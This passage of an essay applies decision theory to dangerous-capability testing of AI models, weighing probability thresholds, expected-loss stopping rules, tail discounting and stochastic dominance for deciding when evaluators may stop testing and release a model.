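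Confidence of 95% doesn't mean a 95% probability that the capability is absent. In the running example, 59 failures are enough to exclude a detection rate of 5% at that confidence level, and the remaining probability that the model has the capability is about 0.5%. If the evaluators had started out 90% sure that it had the capability, the remaining probability would be about 30%.

### Dangers that the tests cannot reach

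These calculations also apply only to the prompts and tools that the evaluators used, and the model might succeed with others. Tests often measure a proxy instead of the dangerous capability itself. Shah and colleagues point out that evaluators can test whether a model helps with multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen, but can't see whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with its help.

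*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on capabilities. *Safety Cases* (2024) asks developers who argue that a system is too weak to do harm to show a large safety margin, because better software around the model could make it dangerous after release. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when tests of some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. If the tasks come from several environments, the number of samples required depends on how much those environments differ. Evaluators who don't know how an attacker will use the model can't measure that difference.

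Suppose that 1% of the prior probability of danger lies in forms that the tests can't detect. That is 0.1 percentage points of the original 10%, and failures do nothing to reduce it. After endless failures the residual probability is still

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.9) ≈ 0.11%,

which is more than a thousand times the threshold of one in a million. To reach the threshold at all, evaluators would have to be confident that fewer than about 1 in 110,000 dangerous models have a capability their methods cannot find.

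A general argument about small probabilities leads to the same problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster really gives its probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

A calculated probability is not very informative if the chance of a flaw in the reasoning behind it is much larger. One test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the Earth. One official figure for the chance that it would do so by creating a strangelet, a hypothetical particle, was about 1 in 50 million. The Uehiro Centre's *These are not the probabilities you are looking for* objects that such figures don't answer the question people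 are asking. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that the physics is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster in that case, the total would be about 1 in 8 million. That is about six times the official figure, and most of it comes from the possibility of error.

The one-in-a-million probability that evaluators calculate after 227 failures has the same weakness, because it assumes that each attempt has a 5% chance of revealing the capability. If there is a 1% chance that the test set-up is so broken that no attempt could succeed, the residual probability again stays at 0.11%.

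The expected-loss rule still ends the search, as it did when half of the dangerous models were out of reach. At the known rate, it stops after 123 attempts for a loss of $1 billion and after 393 for a loss of $1 quadrillion. The expected losses that remain are $1.3 million and $1.1 trillion, respectively. If the developer can take precautions for $1 billion, no amount of testing can justify release without them when the loss exceeds about $900 billion. A threshold leads to the same decision if the developer has to keep the precautions until it meets the threshold. If the threshold only requires more testing, the developer wastes money on tests forever.

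### Where the threshold comes from

The proposed thresholds differ by up to a factor of 200 billion. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because men of that age who feel healthy ignore that possibility. The French mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. According to Kosonen, his reason was that the daily risk of death differs by this amount between the ages of 37 and 47, and that the difference would worry nobody. Monton suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion, the chance of about 50 heads in a row, because he would pay $50 to play the St. Petersburg game. He thinks the choice is subjective within reason.

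| Threshold | Attempts, known 5% rate | Attempts, uniform rate | Cost, uniform rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 137 | 1,110 | $11 million |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | 189 | 16,100 | $161 million |
| 1 in a million | 227 | 111,000 | $1.1 billion |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | 645 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | $2.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The choice of threshold hardly matters if the rate is known. Under a uniform prior on the rate, testing enough to reach Buffon's threshold would cost less than many software projects, while reaching Monton's would cost about 20,000 years of world output.

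The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Buffon derives what people ought to ignore from what they do ignore. His figure also depends on his choice of a day as the unit of time. Over a year, the same man's risk of dying is about 3.5%, high enough that many people in his position buy life insurance.

Nicholas Smith, another philosopher, defends thresholds with an argument about precision. A builder who needs a board 10.5 cm wide can accept one that is a millimetre or two off, and Smith thinks decision theory must allow a similar tolerance around a probability of zero. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, answers that the builder's tolerance has a reason, such as the widths the fittings can take. Smith needs a comparable reason for probabilities. His principle also permits people to ignore a small probability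 but doesn't require them to. An evaluator who pays for another billion attempts still complies with it, so the principle doesn't determine when a whole team should stop.

Wherever the threshold lies, the value of testing suddenly drops to zero there. If a missed capability would kill everyone alive, and each life is valued at the earlier $10 million, the 227th attempt at the known rate is worth about $4.1 billion and the 228th is worth nothing. Above the threshold, the evaluator is as fanatical as before, since a large enough loss justifies any expense at a probability of two in a million. Treating the threshold as vague would spread the drop over several attempts without explaining why it should happen there.

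Lara Buchak's theory has no sudden cut-off. As the Encyclopedia describes it, the theory gives small chances of a gain less than their normal weight, for example by squaring them, so that a probability of ⅛ counts as 1/64. But this does not help with losses. An evaluator facing a 1 in a million risk of catastrophe has a 999,999 in a million chance of avoiding it. Squaring that chance lowers it by almost exactly another 1 in a million, so the risk counts almost double and the evaluator should test more. Even for gains, Buchak must add a threshold to deal with versions of the St. Petersburg game that have larger prizes.

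### Splitting risks and adding them up

Whether a possibility falls below a threshold depends on what counts as one possibility. Every order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, so someone who ignored all outcomes that improbable would ignore every possible order. *Summary*, a digest of a paper by Kosonen on the far future, gives the example of extinction by an asteroid on 4 January 2055. The probability of that is surely negligible, but the probability of extinction by some pandemic this century is not. In the running example, an evaluator could divide the 10% risk equally among 200,000 combinations of weapon, method and target. Each would have a probability of 1 in 2 million, which is already below t, so testing would never begin.

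Kosonen proposes treating outcomes of equal value as one outcome, so that all the pathways leading to a $1 billion loss count together. But losses that differ by a dollar still count separately. A better version, called tail discounting, ranks all outcomes from best to worst and ignores only the two extreme ends, up to a total probability of t at each end. The 10% risk then still counts, however finely it is described.

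Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise form of tail discounting leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help. Kosonen adds that people who ignore small probabilities will sometimes pay for what they could have had for nothing, because a risk can fall below the threshold merely by becoming part of a larger gamble. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of deciding to release a model, and release would carry a 5 in a million risk of losing $1 quadrillion. Before the decision, the overall risk is 5 in 10 million, so the evaluators ignore it. If the company decides on release, the risk rises above the threshold and they will spend $1 million on more tests. Before the decision, however, that spending looks like a waste of $100,000 on average, so under their rule they should pay, say, $50,000 now to stop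 themselves from testing later.

Small risks also accumulate. A thousand releases, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, together have a chance of about 1 in 1,000. With half a million releases, the chance is 39%. Smith replies that the right threshold can differ between decisions, so nobody has to ignore half a million such risks at once. Someone could therefore set a limit of one in a million for all thousand releases together, which leaves one in a billion for each. At the known rate, each model then needs 362 attempts instead of 227, and at the uniform rate it needs 111 million.

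A company must decide whose releases to include in the total. If each company counts only its own, all of them may dismiss their share of a serious common risk. Kosonen gives the example of an incoming asteroid and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires. If operators consider the group instead, what each should do depends on what distant strangers can do, even when their chances of success are independent. Similarly, a company that counted other companies' releases would have to test its own model more because of them.

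The same thing can happen inside a single search. The figures of 227 and 111,000 attempts hold if evaluators apply t to the probability that the model is dangerous. If they instead apply it to the chance that the next attempt will find something, they stop after 169 attempts at the known rate and after only 332 at the uniform rate. In the uniform case, the probability that the model is dangerous is then still 1 in 3,000. The remaining 111,000 or so attempts would almost certainly find the capability if it were there, and at a loss of $1 quadrillion they would save about $330 billion on average. But each attempt on its own has less than a one-in-a-million chance of success. Evaluators who use a threshold should therefore apply it to the probability that the model is dangerous, and judge the search as a whole.

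### Whether larger losses need a lower threshold

At a probability of one in a million, a $1 billion loss has an expected loss of $1,000, while the death of everyone alive has an expected loss of $80 billion. Using the same threshold t for both also has strange consequences for probabilities below t. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that people who exclude an improbable state no longer care whether its outcome is bad or much worse, or whether its probability is small or much smaller. An evaluator whose residual probability is nine in 10 million would refuse to pay $1 to reduce it to one in a billion.

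The natural correction is a lower threshold for larger losses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a principle of this kind: the worse a possible disaster, the less probable it has to be before people should act on it. To make that precise, let T be the largest expected loss that the evaluators will tolerate, and set

t = T/L.

The evaluators then stop when p < T/L, which is the same as pL < T, so this is an expected-loss rule again. If T is $200,000, the cost of an attempt divided by the 5% detection rate, it is the one-more-attempt rule. The threshold is then 1 in 5,000 for a loss of $1 billion and 1 in 5 billion for a loss of $1 quadrillion, and the evaluators make 124 and 393 attempts respectively, as before. If T is the cost of precautions, K, the rule is the earlier condition for release. If the loss has an infinite average, T/L is zero and the evaluators never stop.

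Making the threshold fall more slowly, perhaps with the square root of the loss, does not prevent fanaticism if the threshold still approaches zero as losses grow. However small a probability is, a large enough loss will bring the threshold below it and make the expected loss greater than any fixed cost of testing. To prevent this, t needs a minimum above zero that does not depend on the loss, and the evaluators have to justify that minimum without referring to the stakes.

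*Big Bang, Low Bar* considers the objection that its principle would prohibit almost anything if someone claimed it could cause a large enough disaster. It replies that the objection doesn't matter for AI, because the probabilities people claim there are far from tiny. This answer is fair at the start of a search but weaker after 100,000 failures, as the discussion of Pascal's mugging showed.

### Rounding down what the evidence cannot resolve

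Rethink Priorities tries to give the threshold a better justification. It distinguishes chances that come from a well-understood process, such as a coin landing tails 50 times in a row, from credences that express ignorance about how the world works. It leaves open whether anyone should ignore the chances, but thinks people may ignore very small credences because they have no evidence for choosing one over another. Similarly, someone who measures a board with a ruler marked in centimetres can say that it is between 10 and 11 cm wide but has no basis for choosing between 10.4 and 10.6. A person who gives Pascal's mugger a one-in-a-billion chance of telling the truth has no evidence that distinguishes this from one in 10 billion, or from zero.

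On this view, the threshold comes from the quality of the evidence. The principles of rational choice still hold below it, but people can no longer apply them. Some arbitrariness remains, since someone must decide how imprecise a probability has to be before it is safe to ignore. Rethink Priorities also compares a threshold to the significance level of a scientific test, where researchers accept some errors in exchange for a method that is usually right.

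Evaluators' estimates become imprecise long before they reach one in a million. If evaluators know only that the detection rate is between 1% and 10%, then after 227 failures the remaining probability that the model has the capability could be anything from 1.1% to 1 in 220 billion. Someone who rounded that whole range down to zero would ignore a risk that may exceed 1%. Worse, a team with cruder methods would have a wider range and could stop sooner, so knowing less about the model would become a reason to test it less.

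In Rethink Priorities' version of the asteroid case, the evidence shows only that a missile's chance of success lies between zero and 1 in 900 million. Rethink Priorities admits that rounding down seems reckless when doing nothing could be catastrophic. Its best answer draws on the philosopher Sarah Moss, who holds that people may act on any credence their evidence allows and may choose among those credences for practical reasons. People should then act on a credence near the top of the range, because lacking a needed missile may kill everyone, while an unnecessary one only wastes money. For a missed capability, that means acting on the 1.1% and continuing to test or taking precautions.

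Rounding down is more plausible when serious errors are possible in every direction. For example, a terrorist might steal the missile and use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Comparing many such possibilities depends on tiny differences that nobody can estimate. Choosing whether to release or delay a model can be like this if delay might let a competitor's worse model take its place. An evaluator could then set aside the most speculative disasters on both sides and decide using the probabilities that the evidence supports. Deciding whether to spend another $10,000 on an attempt usually doesn't involve serious risks on both sides, because the harm from an unnecessary attempt is small and well understood.

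### Letting dominance decide

Christian Tarsney's proposal needs no threshold. As *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes it, people act rationally as long as no other option stochastically dominates the one they choose. This rule excludes few choices when a decision is considered in isolation, but uncertainty about the rest of the world can make one option dominate another. With enough background uncertainty, an option with a higher expected value always dominates. Much more is needed when the advantage depends on a tiny probability of a huge gain, so people can often rationally refuse long shots.

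A simple model shows what this implies for testing. Let q be the chance that the next attempt averts the loss L, and c the cost of the attempt. Suppose that all other harm in the world varies independently around its average, with larger deviations becoming exponentially rarer in both directions (a Laplace distribution), and let b be the average size of the deviation. Making the attempt then dominates stopping if, to a very close approximation,

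q × b × (1 − e^(−L/b)) > c.

This is the one-more-attempt rule with a bounded loss. A loss L much smaller than b counts almost in full, and no loss counts as more than b. If b is $1 trillion, dominance requires at most 258 attempts at the known rate and about 3,330 at the uniform rate, however large the loss. If b is $1 quadrillion, the limits are 393 and 105,000.

So dominance yields a finite minimum without requiring a threshold or ceiling, but it doesn't determine where to stop. With b at $1 trillion, a known 5% rate and a loss of $1 quadrillion, stopping begins to dominate another attempt only after about 19,750 failures, so any number of attempts between 258 and 19,750 is permissible.

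The minimum also depends on facts unrelated to the model. If the harm elsewhere follows a normal distribution, whose tails are thinner, no amount of testing dominates release, and the evaluators may skip testing entirely. If they learn more about the rest of the world, b falls and they may test less. Wilkinson criticizes this kind of dependence in the Egyptology objection to opponents of fanaticism. If b is as large as Tarsney's argument about life in the universe implies, dominance requires nearly as much testing as expected loss does.

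### Numbers for frontier AI

California's SB 53 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both define catastrophic harm but set no maximum probability for it, leaving the acceptable risk to judgment. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi checked whether published evaluations were large enough, using success-rate thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Those thresholds concern how often a model succeeds in a test, not the chance that releasing the model leads to a catastrophe.

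Estimates of the total risk from AI are far above any of the thresholds in the table. *Summary* mentions a median expert estimate of 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century, and uses 0.1% as a cautious assumption. Kosonen concludes that existential risks are too probable for a reasonable threshold to exclude. But the total could be that high even if every release met a one-in-a-million limit, since about 50,000 releases at that limit would add up to a 5% chance of catastrophe. Anyone setting a threshold for frontier AI would therefore have to specify which harm it covers, over what period, and whether it applies to one model, one company or the whole industry.

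Developers would also have to be able to meet the threshold. If 1% of the danger lies in forms that the tests can't detect, elicitation alone can't meet even Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, because the residual probability never falls below 0.11%. A developer could meet it by adding safeguards that prevent at least 91% of the remaining catastrophes. For a threshold of one in a million, the safeguards would have to prevent more than 99.9%, and the developer would need evidence that they do.
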